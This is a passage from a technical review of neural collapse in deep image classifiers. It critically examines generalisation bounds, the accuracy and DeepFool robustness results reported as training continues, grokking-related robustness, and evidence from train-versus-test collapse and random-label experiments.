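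This is a strong result about the training objective, but it does not show that gradient descent reaches the optimum. It assumes very little about the data, mainly that identical inputs have the same label, so it should also hold for shuffled labels. Collapse can therefore be the best solution for training even when the labels contain nothing that helps classify new images.

### A network that sees the data

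Wu and Mondelli put the images back into the problem. Their feature map is an average over infinitely many neurons,

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[a\,\sigma(\langle u, x\rangle)\big],$$

where $u$ holds a neuron's input weights, $a$ its output weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed S-shaped function. A linear last layer follows, and training minimises squared error. A new image goes through the same formula as a training image, so test error has a meaning in this model.

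To bound the test error, they assume that the classes are linearly separable in the input. For each class $c$ there must be a vector $u_c$ of limited length with $\langle u_c, x\rangle \ge \tau$ for every image of that class and $\langle u_c, x\rangle < -\tau$ for every other image. Training has two stages: it first finds the best feature layer for a fixed last layer, then adjusts both together. With $N$ training images and $C$ classes, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

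$$\text{test error} \ \le\ a_1\,\frac{\log(a_2 N/\delta_0)}{\sqrt{2N}} + 6C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{N}},$$

and that after enough training the within-class share of the feature variance is at most $\delta_0$, apart from exceptional periods of limited total length. The constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ do not depend on $N$.

The bound on test error tends to zero as the training set grows, but collapse does not produce the low error. A smaller $\delta_0$ means deeper collapse, yet it makes the bound slightly larger. Wu and Mondelli also need separable data for the test error result but not for collapse. Elsewhere in the paper, they prove that wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, the matrix of training features is close to $W^\dagger Y$, which has the same column for every image of a class.

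The bound is of little use as a numerical prediction. For ten classes, 50,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the term with $6C$ alone is 0.52. That term falls below 0.01 only with about 133 million images. The separability assumption also means that a linear classifier on the raw pixels would already make no mistakes, which is far from true of ordinary photographs.

### Margin bounds

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, try to explain why test accuracy can go on improving after training error has reached zero. Their answer is that the smallest gap between the correct score and any other score on the training images keeps growing:

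$$\gamma_{\min} = \min_{i,\,c,\,c'\neq c}\ \langle w_c - w_{c'},\ h_{i,c}\rangle .$$

They prove in the free-feature model that this margin grows without limit as the cross-entropy loss goes to zero, because the total training loss is at least $\log(1+e^{-\gamma_{\min}})$. A total loss of 0.01 therefore implies a margin of at least 4.6, and a loss of 0.0001 implies at least 9.2. The margin did rise as the loss approached zero in their experiments with three network designs on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, but the inequality already guarantees this.

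They then connect the margin to new images through a standard bound for two classes, applied to every pair. If every pair has the same margin $\gamma$ and each class has $n$ training images, their result simplifies to

$$\text{test error} \ \lesssim\ (C-1)\left[\frac{\mathfrak{R}_n}{\gamma} + \sqrt{\frac{\log\log_2(4K/\gamma)}{n}}\,\right].$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family of possible networks can fit random signs on $n$ images, and $K$ is the largest score gap any network in the family can produce. The $\lesssim$ omits a term that depends on the required confidence. A larger margin lowers the bound, so on this account longer training improves accuracy by widening the margin.

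However, this margin, like the class margin in the previous section, can grow just because the last layer's weights get longer. The bound also requires a finite $K$, and since $\gamma$ cannot exceed $K$, the margin cannot grow indefinitely within one family. Doubling the allowed length of the weights doubles $\mathfrak{R}_n$, $K$ and $\gamma$, so the bound does not change. Only growth relative to the length of the weights could explain better accuracy. Such growth is plausible, because features move closer to their centres and, by the result of Soudry and colleagues, the last layer turns towards the max-margin direction, but the theorem about $\gamma_{\min}$ does not establish it.

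The bound is also too large to predict a network's error rate. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, the square-root term contributes at least 10.6 percentage points even if $\gamma$ equals $K$. The omitted confidence term adds 24.6 points at 95 per cent confidence. The bound is therefore above 35 per cent even without the complexity term, and ordinary networks have far lower error rates.

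### Same geometry, different accuracy

Gao and colleagues also ask whether networks with the same collapsed geometry must be equally accurate. Here they use the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the feature map. Between a training image $x'$ and a new image $x$ of the same class $c$, the score gap to class $c'$ can fall by at most $L\,\|w_c-w_{c'}\|\,\|x-x'\|$. The new image is therefore safe from confusion with $c'$ if

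$$\|x-x'\| \ <\ \frac{\gamma_{c,c'}}{L\,\|w_c-w_{c'}\|} .$$

Let $\mathcal{N}_c$ be the number of balls needed to cover all possible images of class $c$, when their radius is the smallest of these safe distances. If every class has at least $\mathcal{N}_c$ training images, then

$$\text{accuracy} \ >\ 1 - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathcal{N}_c .$$

In an exact simplex, every pair of classes has the same safe distance, so the bound is the same whichever corner each class is assigned to. Real networks only come close to a simplex. Gao and colleagues measured large differences between the margins of different pairs on CIFAR-10, even late in training. The bound then depends on which classes get the narrow margins, because a class with very varied images needs more balls and is affected more by a small radius. They suggest that an arrangement with cats closer to dogs than to vehicles may be easier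 to learn, since cat and dog images are more alike.

Covering numbers grow extremely fast with dimension. About ten balls of radius 0.05 cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs at least four trillion. The authors consider the required sample size almost unachievable for real images, and they offer another theorem that doesn't use covering numbers.

That replacement fails for a different reason. Its proof requires the margin, divided by $\|w_c-w_{c'}\|$, to exceed $\sqrt{N/C}$, which is about 71 for CIFAR-10. This normalised margin cannot exceed the length of the longest feature vector, so that length would also have to be above 71. At that length, one error term in the bound is greater than 1, so the theorem's lower bound on accuracy is negative.

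Their experiment is more informative. They fixed the last layer as a simplex before training, then made ten versions with the corners assigned to different classes and ten with the simplex rotated. They trained each version with the same random seed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy with a loss near zero, but their test accuracies differed noticeably.

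The cause of the spread is less clear. A simplex is symmetrical, so reassigning classes to its corners is equivalent to rotating or reflecting it. With the initial weights fixed, this is much like changing the random seed, which also changes accuracy. However, some runs used only 6 features for ten classes, or 64 for a hundred. These are too few dimensions for a simplex, so some centres have closer neighbours than others, and the assignment of classes to centres could affect accuracy. Either way, the results are evidence against the idea that the training geometry alone determines test accuracy.

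### Variance bounds

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, work with a quantity that has the same meaning for training images and new ones. For two classes with image distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, their class-distance normalised variance is

$$V(P_1,P_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P_1)+\mathrm{Var}(P_2)}{2\,\|\mu(P_1)-\mu(P_2)\|^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the average squared distance of a class's feature vectors from their mean $\mu$. As a follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), points out, NC1 alone does not make this ratio vanish: the centres must also stay far enough apart, which follows from NC2 with properly scaled features.

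The ratio limits the error of the nearest-class-centre rule. With $C$ classes of equal size and centres estimated from $n$ images each, Galanti, György and Hutter prove

$$\text{expected error} \ \le\ 16\,(C-1)\left(\frac1s+\frac1n\right)\overline V ,$$

where $\overline V$ is the average ratio over all pairs of classes. In general $s=1$. If the feature vectors of every class spread equally in all directions around their mean, $s$ equals $p$, the number of features.

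Take two classes whose means are 10 apart, each with an average squared distance of 1 from its mean. Then

$$V = \frac{1+1}{2\times 10^2} = 0.01 ,$$

and with 500 images per class the general bound is $16 \times 1.002 \times 0.01$, or 16 per cent. Much of this allows for errors in the estimated centres. If we knew the means exactly, a mistake would require a feature vector at least 5 away from its own mean, which is a squared distance of 25. Since the average squared distance is 1, at most one image in 25 can be that far out, so the error is at most 4 per cent.

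A class can come close to that limit. Suppose 25 of every 26 images lie 0.2 from the class mean, on the side away from the other class, and the remaining one lies 5 from the mean towards the other class, right on the boundary. The average squared distance from the mean is still 1, but moving the images slightly towards the other class would misclassify 3.8 per cent of them.

The bound is much lower if we know more about the shape of the classes. With 100 features and an equal spread in all directions, it falls to 0.19 per cent. If the feature vectors are also Gaussian, their standard deviation in each direction is 0.1, so the boundary is 50 standard deviations away and errors are practically impossible. A ratio of 0.01 is therefore compatible with very different error rates. For ten classes, the general bound at this ratio is 144 per cent, which gives no information.

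These bounds use the ratio for new images. Anyone with enough labelled new images to measure it could count the mistakes directly. To predict accuracy from training data, we need to know when a low training ratio carries over, and here Galanti, György and Hutter prove that with high probability

$$V_{\text{new}} \ \le\ (V_{\text{train}} + B)\,(1+A)^2, \qquad A = \frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{\|\mu(P_1)-\mu(P_2)\|}.$$

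$\varepsilon_c$ is an upper bound on the distance between the training centre of class $c$ and its true mean. $B$ depends on these bounds and on how much the average squared length of the feature vectors differs between training and new images. $A$ and $B$ usually shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training images per class.

Suppose $V_{\text{train}}$ is 0.001, $A$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 0.005. The ratio on new data is then at most 0.0073. If training continues to perfect collapse while $A$ and $B$ stay the same, this bound only falls to 0.0061. Once the training ratio is well below $B$, further collapse barely lowers the bound, which then depends almost entirely on how closely the training averages match the true ones. A network that has memorised shuffled labels can have a tiny training ratio, but its averages for new images will be quite different from its training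 averages.

The paper also derives limits on these differences from the network's weights, but they are far too loose for practical use. The limits grow with the product of the layers' stretching factors. Even if that product is 1, the limit on the distance between a training centre and the true mean is about 14,500 for an 18-layer network with 512 features and 5,000 images per class, although no feature vector in such a network can be longer than about 1,250.

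The same approach extends to classes that were absent from training, which matters when people reuse a trained feature map for a new task. If the training classes and the new classes are random draws from the same pool, the expected ratio for new classes is at most the average for the training classes plus a term of order

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{C}\,\Delta^2},$$

where $C$ is the number of training classes and logarithms and some constants are left out. $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the means of any two classes in the pool, under any feature map that training might choose. Galanti, György and Hutter concede that nothing guarantees a reasonably large $\Delta$. The bound does correctly suggest that more training classes should help. In their experiments, networks trained on up to 60 classes had lower ratios on new classes as the number of training classes rose, and they learned new classes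 more accurately from five examples each.

### Depth bounds

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that networks collapse even on random labels, so the last layer's geometry cannot by itself indicate good generalisation. They look at earlier layers. A network's effective depth is the index of the first layer at which the nearest-class-centre rule, applied to that layer's outputs, mislabels at most a small share $\epsilon$ of the training images. The minimal depth $d_{\min}(S)$ of a data set $S$ is the smallest depth at which some choice of weights could meet this error limit.

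The bound compares these depths. The network is trained on one half of the labelled data, $S_1$, and tested on the other half, $S_2$. If it has effective depth 4 and mislabels 20 per cent of $S_2$, then a depth of about 4 is enough to fit $S_1$ together with a copy of $S_2$ in which 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, because the network's own answers on $S_2$ are such a set of labels.

Suppose that a random 10 per cent of the labels in $S_2$ are replaced with wrong ones, and that fitting $S_1$ together with this altered half, $\tilde S_2$, takes a depth of at least 6. Fitting 20 per cent wrong labels should be no easier, so it should also take a depth of at least 6. This contradicts the depth of 4, so the network's error must have been below about 10 per cent.

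For a share $r$ of altered labels, the formal version is

$$\text{expected error} \ \le\ P\big[\,d(h) \ge d_{\min}(S_1\cup\tilde S_2)\,\big] + (1+\alpha)\,r + \delta_1 + \delta_2 ,$$

where $d(h)$ is the effective depth averaged over random initial weights and $\alpha$ is a small allowance. $\delta_1$ is the probability that the network's mistakes are not spread uniformly over images and wrong classes. $\delta_2$ is the probability that fitting more wrong labels takes less depth than fitting fewer. If the effective depth is always below the minimal depth when $r$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1, the error is at most 11 per cent plus $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$.

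Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul report that this gives informative estimates of test error where older bounds give none. The assumption about uniform mistakes is doubtful even for CIFAR-10, where they consider it nearly true, because classifiers confuse cats with dogs much more often than with trucks. Mistakes that follow such a pattern may be easier to fit than random ones, in which case a network could make many of them at a small depth.

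The minimal depth is also hard to establish. Training a network successfully shows that its depth is sufficient, but if training a shallower one fails, suitable weights may still exist. An estimate from training can therefore be too high, which makes the bound look better than it is.

The bound does suggest why the network could be accurate on new data, since the network separates the classes at a smaller depth than memorising wrong labels would require. But the bound is less useful for estimating test error, because it uses the correct labels of $S_2$, which the network never saw in training, and those labels could be used to measure the error directly. With CIFAR-10 divided in half, $S_2$ contains 25,000 images, and counting the network's mistakes on them would give its error to within 0.9 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, with no assumption about depth.

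## Accuracy and robustness measured as training continues

None of the bounds in the previous section shows that deeper collapse makes a real network more accurate, so the 2020 claim depends heavily on measurements. Papyan and colleagues compared their networks when the training error first reached zero with the same networks at the end of training. If collapse has the claimed benefits, the later networks should be more accurate and harder to attack.

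### The 2020 accuracy results

Papyan and colleagues trained three network designs. VGG is a plain stack of layers, ResNet adds shortcuts around its layers, and each layer of a DenseNet also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 (larger photographs with few training labels) and ImageNet, which they cut to 600 images per class. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting or flipping the training images. Without it, a network memorises its training images more easily but is usually less accurate.

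The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Papyan and colleagues tried 25 starting rates for each design on each of the six smaller collections and 10 on ImageNet, for a total of 480 trained networks. For each of the 21 pairs of a design and a collection, they kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch. The table gives each selected network's test accuracy in per cent, first at zero training error and then at the last epoch.

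| Collection | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
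| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points and the mean was 0.50. If rises and falls were equally likely, 18 or more rises would happen less than once in a thousand tries, so the overall increase is probably not due to chance.

Some of the gains are tiny, though. ResNet's gain on CIFAR-100 amounts to 2 images out of 10,000, and DenseNet's gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 5 images each. Each learning rate had only one run, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different random seed. The largest fall is much bigger than these gains, with DenseNet losing 2.66 points on ImageNet, or about 1,330 of the 50,000 test images.

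The gains are also uneven. STL10 accounts for 58 per cent of the total gain, and without it the mean is 0.24 points. VGG gained 1.23 points on average, ResNet 0.26 and DenseNet 0.01. Papyan and colleagues observed collapse in all three designs but did not test whether the networks that collapsed furthest gained the most.

They write that test accuracy "continues improving steadily". Two measurements per network can't establish this, because accuracy could also have jumped at one moment, or peaked between the measurements and then declined.

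### What changed besides collapse

A sudden jump is quite plausible because of the training schedule. Papyan and colleagues divided the learning rate by ten twice during training, after about 117 and 233 of the 350 epochs, or after 150 and 225 of the 300 epochs on ImageNet. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce around a good solution. A drop in the rate lets them settle, which often improves test accuracy straight away. If a network reached zero training error before one of these drops, its last-epoch accuracy includes that improvement. The drop may well speed up collapse too, in which case accuracy and collapse would increase together without either causing the other.

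Weight decay is another candidate. It shrinks the weights a little at every step, and it went on doing so throughout the terminal phase.

Selecting networks by their final accuracy also favours the last epoch. If five learning rates work equally well and their final accuracies differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of the five will finish about 0.23 points above their average on average. If that network's accuracy was average at zero training error, the table would show a gain of 0.23 points even though longer training had achieved nothing. The effect is probably smaller than this, because a network that is lucky at the end was probably somewhat lucky at zero training error too. But the bias still favours the claim, which makes the three falls in accuracy more striking than they look.

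The study also has no comparison network that trained for equally long, on the same images and schedule, without collapsing. Its results therefore support only the weakest of the three readings, that collapse usually accompanies better accuracy. Papyan and colleagues conclude that collapse "aids in" the improvement, but the results cannot show that it is a cause. The three falls in accuracy also count against the strongest reading, because those networks made more mistakes on new images at the end of training than at zero training error, even though their within-class variation kept shrinking.

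### How much harder the networks became to attack

For robustness, Papyan and colleagues used DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016. It looks for the shortest change that alters the network's answer. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class $k$. DeepFool treats this gap as if it changed in a straight line near the image, which puts the boundary with class $k$ at an estimated distance of

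$$\frac{g_k(x)}{\|\nabla g_k(x)\|}.$$

The gradient $\nabla g_k(x)$ shows how fast the gap changes with each colour value. DeepFool moves the image to the closest estimated boundary, checks the network's predicted class, and repeats the calculation from there if the class hasn't changed.

Papyan and colleagues attacked 100 test images in each of the 21 cases. They divided the length of each perturbation $r(x_i)$ by the length of the image and took the average:

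$$\rho = \mathrm{Ave}_i\ \frac{\|r(x_i)\|}{\|x_i\|}.$$

Between zero training error and the last epoch, the ratio of the DeepFool perturbation's length to the image's length rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. For an image of length 30, the median gain lengthens the perturbation by about 0.76. Papyan and colleagues report that most of the improvement during training came in the terminal phase.

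The mean is almost ten times the median, so a minority of cases must have had very large gains. The 21 gains add up to 5.15. The eleven smallest are at most 0.0252 each, or 0.28 together, so the other ten average at least 0.49. In those ten, the perturbation grew on average by about half the length of the image. Such a large increase could mean either that those networks became very robust or that DeepFool had stopped working well on them.

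DeepFool's results can be misleading because it finds a perturbation that changes the network's prediction, but not necessarily the smallest one. The length it reports is therefore an upper bound on the smallest length, which may be much lower. For example, if the smallest perturbation has length 0.5 throughout training, but DeepFool finds one of length 0.6 early on and one of length 0.9 later, the ratio rises although the network is no more robust.

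DeepFool's straight-line estimate can overstate the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose that the score gap is 1 at the image and shrinks by 0.5 per unit of distance nearby, but drops below zero at a distance of 0.05 and stays there. DeepFool's first step has length $1/0.5 = 2$. The predicted class has changed, so the attack stops and reports 2, which is forty times the true distance. A network whose score gap becomes flatter around its images and steeper near the decision boundary can therefore look more robust under DeepFool even if the boundary does not move.

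A smaller problem is that the ratio measures how hard it is to change the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. At the end of training, VGG misclassified about half of the ImageNet test images. If those wrong answers became harder to change, this would count as better robustness.

A higher ratio also does not necessarily mean that the final network is robust in practice. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* found that small attacks still move images' representations from one corner of the simplex to another.

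### The same experiments with squared error

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, repeated the measurements on five of the datasets, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because squared error needs an extra adjustment when there are many classes. The networks trained with squared error also collapsed, and tended to do so faster than those trained with cross-entropy.

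Test accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases, by a median of 0.96 percentage points and a mean of 1.83. The largest gain was ResNet's on SVHN, from 85.18 to 92.65 per cent. The exception was DenseNet on SVHN, which fell from 95.61 to 95.23 per cent. These results usefully repeat the 2020 pattern, but the optimisation method and the way of choosing networks were the same, so the same doubts apply.

Comparing the two studies suggests that faster collapse may not lead to better accuracy. The squared-error networks collapsed faster but finished below the corresponding cross-entropy networks in 11 of the 15 cases, and their accuracy was 2.9 points lower on average over all 15. ResNet on CIFAR-10, for instance, reached 76.39 per cent with squared error and 89.44 with cross-entropy.

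Some of this gap comes from depth, since that ResNet had 50 layers in the later study and 18 in the earlier one. In the seven cases with the same depth, the squared-error networks were only 0.3 points worse on average. Han, Papyan and Donoho describe the accuracies under the two losses as comparable, which is fair for those seven cases. But even in those cases, the networks that tended to collapse faster were no more accurate.

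The reported DeepFool gains are much larger. The ratio rose by a median of 0.1762 and a mean of 0.9278, and robustness was sometimes several orders of magnitude better than with cross-entropy. But if these figures are differences in the ratio itself, as in the earlier study, they are too large to be correct.

The average ratio is limited because subtracting an image from itself leaves a blank image, with every value at zero. This perturbation is as long as the original image, so its ratio is 1. For every image whose predicted class differs from the blank image's, the smallest successful perturbation therefore has a ratio of at most 1. An image that shares the blank image's predicted class can instead be changed into an image with a different predicted class, which takes a ratio of at most 2 if the two images are equally long. The average ratio can therefore be at most about 1.1 if a tenth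 of the images share the blank image's class, and not much above 1.5 even if half do.

The gains in the 15 cases add up to 13.9, and the eight smallest contribute at most 1.4, so the other seven must average at least 1.79. The final ratios must be at least as large as the gains, so in at least one network DeepFool's perturbations were much longer than the smallest ones that would have worked.

A likely cause is that the network's scores barely change near the image. A network that fits its squared-error targets well has a score gap of about 1. If the gap changes by only 0.01 per unit of distance near the image, DeepFool's first step has length 100. A typical CIFAR-10 image has length 55 after the standardisation these studies used, so the ratio of step length to image length is 1.8. The smaller gains could still be real, but DeepFool alone cannot confirm them.

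Elad, Simon and Aberdam (2020), in *Another step toward demystifying deep neural networks*, a commentary in the journal that published the original study, cast some doubt on a close connection between collapse and generalisation. By 2022, Han, Papyan and Donoho, who made the original claim, were also more cautious. They list the relationship to generalisation among their open questions and note that within-class variation shrinks much more slowly on test images than on training images. In an AIhub interview, *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), they say they hope future work will use such measurements to predict test accuracy and adversarial robustness.

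### Robustness that appears late in training

Better evidence that long training can increase robustness comes from research on grokking. This is the name for a delayed improvement, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for a similar delay in robustness. They trained networks on unaltered images and attacked test images throughout training. (Long adversarial training often has the opposite effect, with robust accuracy on new images falling.)

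Humayun and colleagues mainly used an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves every colour value in an image by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change to each value within a limit. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as high as accuracy on unaltered test images, which had levelled off long before. They saw the same delay in other networks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

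Near-equal accuracy with and without an attack is remarkable for ordinary training, but an attack that did nothing would produce the same result. Cross-entropy training without weight decay can keep widening the gap between the correct class's score and the others. Once the gap passes about 100, the gradient of the loss is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Without a gradient to follow, PGD leaves the image unchanged.

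On all datasets except MNIST, PGD took 10 steps of 0.0156 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unless it started from a random point instead of the original image, it could change each value by at most 0.156, so it could not reach the two largest limits in the study, 0.16 and 0.20.

Humayun and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Robustness to AutoAttack also rose late in training, so vanishing gradients are less likely to explain the whole effect. But they describe this check for a run in which accuracy on unaltered test images also improved late, so it is unclear whether it covers the CIFAR-10 ResNet, whose accuracy on such images had improved early.

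The "always" in their title is too strong, at least for delayed accuracy. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), four of five networks of depth 2 improved after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps. None of the five networks of depth 4 improved within 400,000 steps. Three of five networks of depth 8 did, with the help of shortcut connections and layer normalisation.

The explanation that Humayun and colleagues propose does not mention class centres. Many networks are built from neurons that behave linearly on either side of a switching point. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region $\omega$ the whole network is a simple linear formula:

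$$f(x) = A_\omega x + b_\omega .$$

The network's slope can change only at the borders between regions. To estimate how much it changes near an image, Humayun and colleagues count the neurons whose switching points cut through a small neighbourhood of the image. They call this count the local complexity.

In most of the experiments, local complexity first fell, then rose while the network was fitting its training images, and then fell again. During this second fall, which came before robustness improved, the region borders moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary. In one MNIST network, two flat slices through the input space near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

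Having few bends in the network's map near an image could plausibly make the network more robust, because a decision boundary is then less likely to lie right beside the image. But the network also becomes steeper near the boundary, and DeepFool can report perturbations that are far too long when the map is flat around the image and steep at the boundary. The same change could therefore make the network more robust and also lead DeepFool to overestimate its robustness.

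It is unknown whether neural collapse plays any part. Humayun and colleagues mention that collapse may be connected to the movement of the region borders, but do not investigate this. They used a different optimiser from the 2020 study and, in most experiments, no weight decay. In networks trained on random MNIST labels, the borders moved later when there were more labels to memorise, so fitting the training images does not by itself determine when the borders move.

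Humayun and colleagues' results with batch normalisation are the hardest to reconcile with the 2020 claim. Batch normalisation rescales the signals in each layer using their average and spread over a small batch of images. They left it out of their main experiments. When they added it to networks on CIFAR-10, late robustness either did not appear or came much later. They attribute this to batch normalisation keeping the region borders close to the training images. On the full ImageNet collection, local complexity in a ResNet with batch normalisation kept rising and did not show the later fall.

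All the networks in the two DeepFool studies used batch normalisation. They underwent neural collapse, and DeepFool needed larger perturbations to fool them as training continued. The grokking experiments, however, suggest that networks with batch normalisation gain little robustness from longer training. Training length does not obviously explain the disagreement, since 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 is about 137,000 steps, and robustness in the ResNet without batch normalisation began to rise after only 10,000. Perhaps the learning-rate drops and weight decay made the networks in the DeepFool studies more robust despite batch normalisation, or perhaps much of the gain measured with DeepFool was not real. Running AutoAttack on the 2020 networks, once at zero training error and once at the last epoch, would help to decide between these explanations.

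## How collapse on training data relates to performance on new data

A network can show train collapse without test collapse, and Hui and colleagues measured how much the two differ in practice. Other researchers changed the labels, the optimiser or the amount of collapse to see whether performance on new data changed too.

### What collapse on new images would mean

Hui and colleagues define collapse as a property of a training procedure, and they consider only NC1. Let $h_S^t$ be the feature map after $t$ steps of training on the image set $S$. Train collapse means that there are distinct points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$ with

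$$\lim_{t\to\infty} h_S^t(x_i) = \mu_{y_i} \quad\text{for every training image } x_i \text{ with label } y_i .$$

For new images they define a weak and a strong form:

$$\text{weak:}\ \ \lim_{t\to\infty} h_S^t(x) \in \{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C\}, \qquad \text{strong:}\ \ \lim_{t\to\infty} h_S^t(x) = \mu_{y^*(x)} .$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the most probable class for the image $x$, which the best possible classifier would choose. Under the weak form, a new image must map exactly to one of the points, but not necessarily the right one. Both forms must hold for training sets of every size, and only the training time goes to infinity.

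The condition about size makes strong test collapse unattainable in practice. Suppose we train a network on ten photographs, one for each class. Train collapse is easy, since the network only has to map ten images to ten points. Strong test collapse would mean that practically every other photograph of a cat also landed on the cat point, so a network trained on ten examples would be enough to classify any image as well as possible.

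Without this condition, the definition would require collapse only as the number of training images grows without limit. It would then barely address the difficult part, which is learning from a limited number of images, so Hui and colleagues do not count the earlier result by Galanti, György and Hutter as test collapse.

Weak test collapse is possible, but a network can have it without being accurate. One can give any trained network extra layers that replace each feature vector with a list containing a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. Every image then maps to one of $C$ points, and the predictions stay the same, so accuracy does not change. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weak test collapse, because the network would have to map a continuous range of images onto only $C$ points.

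Train collapse is not necessary for accuracy either. Hui and colleagues point to networks trained for less than one epoch, which never see the same image twice. These networks do not fit their training images closely enough to collapse, but Nakkiran and others found in earlier experiments that they can be as accurate as networks that collapse.

### How tightly new images cluster

Hui and colleagues measured collapse by dividing the average squared distance of feature vectors from their class centre by the average squared distance of the centres from the global mean. They calculated this ratio separately for training and test images, using each set's own centres. For weak test collapse, they replaced the class centres with the centres of clusters that an algorithm found without using the labels.

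They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL10 for 80,000 steps, well past the point where training error reached zero. In every case the test ratio stayed clearly above the training ratio and never became negligible. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the training ratio approached zero while both versions of the test ratio levelled off. The training ratio did not always get close to zero, for example with VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL10.

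The levelling-off is weaker evidence about the limit than it looks, because the learning rate fell towards zero during each run and the features were bound to stop moving near the end. But the same is true of the training features, so the falling learning rate doesn't explain the gap between the two ratios.

Kothapalli objects that nobody has set a threshold below which a network counts as collapsed. He notes that the test ratio of the ResNet on CIFAR-10 is about as low as the training ratio of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. If the ImageNet network has collapsed on its training images, it is odd to say that the CIFAR-10 network has not collapsed on its test images. This is a good objection to a yes-or-no verdict, but it does not affect the comparison between training and test images within one network. Galanti, György and Hutter also found a gap on a reduced version of ImageNet, where the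 class-distance normalised variance was about ten times as high on test images as on training images.

Tighter clustering of new images seems to go with higher accuracy. In results that Kothapalli compares, a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 had a normalised variance of about 0.5 on test images, and the nearest-class-centre rule labelled about 60 per cent of them correctly. A convolutional network had a variance of about 0.25 and an accuracy of about 85 per cent. The fully connected network's training images also had a variance of about 0.5 earlier in training, when the rule labelled 60 per cent of them correctly.

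These few points, read from graphs, suggest that how tightly a set of images clusters is a fair guide to how well the nearest-class-centre rule classifies that set. By the end of training, though, the clustering of the training images no longer seems to be a guide to the test images.

### More images, less train collapse

In another experiment, Hui and colleagues trained the 18-layer ResNet on 12,500, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They stopped each run once the training loss fell to one millionth. As the training set grew, the network became more accurate and its test features clustered more tightly, but its training features clustered less tightly. A VGG network trained on parts of FashionMNIST showed the same pattern.

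Among these networks, greater train collapse went with lower accuracy, which counts against using train collapse as a sign of a good network. It does not show that collapse harms accuracy, because the networks were trained on different amounts of data. More images give a network more to learn from, but they are also harder to gather into tight clusters.

Hui and colleagues expect that, with unlimited training, the training ratio would reach zero for every size of training set, so the differences in train collapse exist only because each run stopped. The test ratio would still depend on the number of training images. Error follows the same pattern, since a large enough network reaches zero training error with any amount of data, while its test error still depends on how much data it had.

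They also warn against treating the link between test clustering and accuracy as a discovery about how networks generalise. If the features of new images varied widely within each class, the network's decisions would be erratic, so the clusters almost have to tighten somewhat as test error falls.

### Random labels

The clearest evidence that collapse can occur without generalisable learning comes from training on random labels, which carry no information about the images. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu and colleagues (2021) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained fully connected networks and 18-layer ResNets of different widths. Wider networks had lower training error and collapsed further. The widest memorised all the random labels, and their features collapsed much as they do with correct labels.

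Such a network can do no better than chance (10 per cent here) on new images, yet the nearest-class-centre rule classifies its training images almost perfectly. In this experiment, the collapse reflects that the network was large enough to fit whatever labels it was given.

So training on random labels can produce a collapsed network that does no better than guessing on new data. A defender of the 2020 claim could reply that random labels are artificial, and that Papyan and colleagues used standard, mostly correct labels. Partly wrong labels are much closer to what real datasets contain.

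### Partly wrong labels

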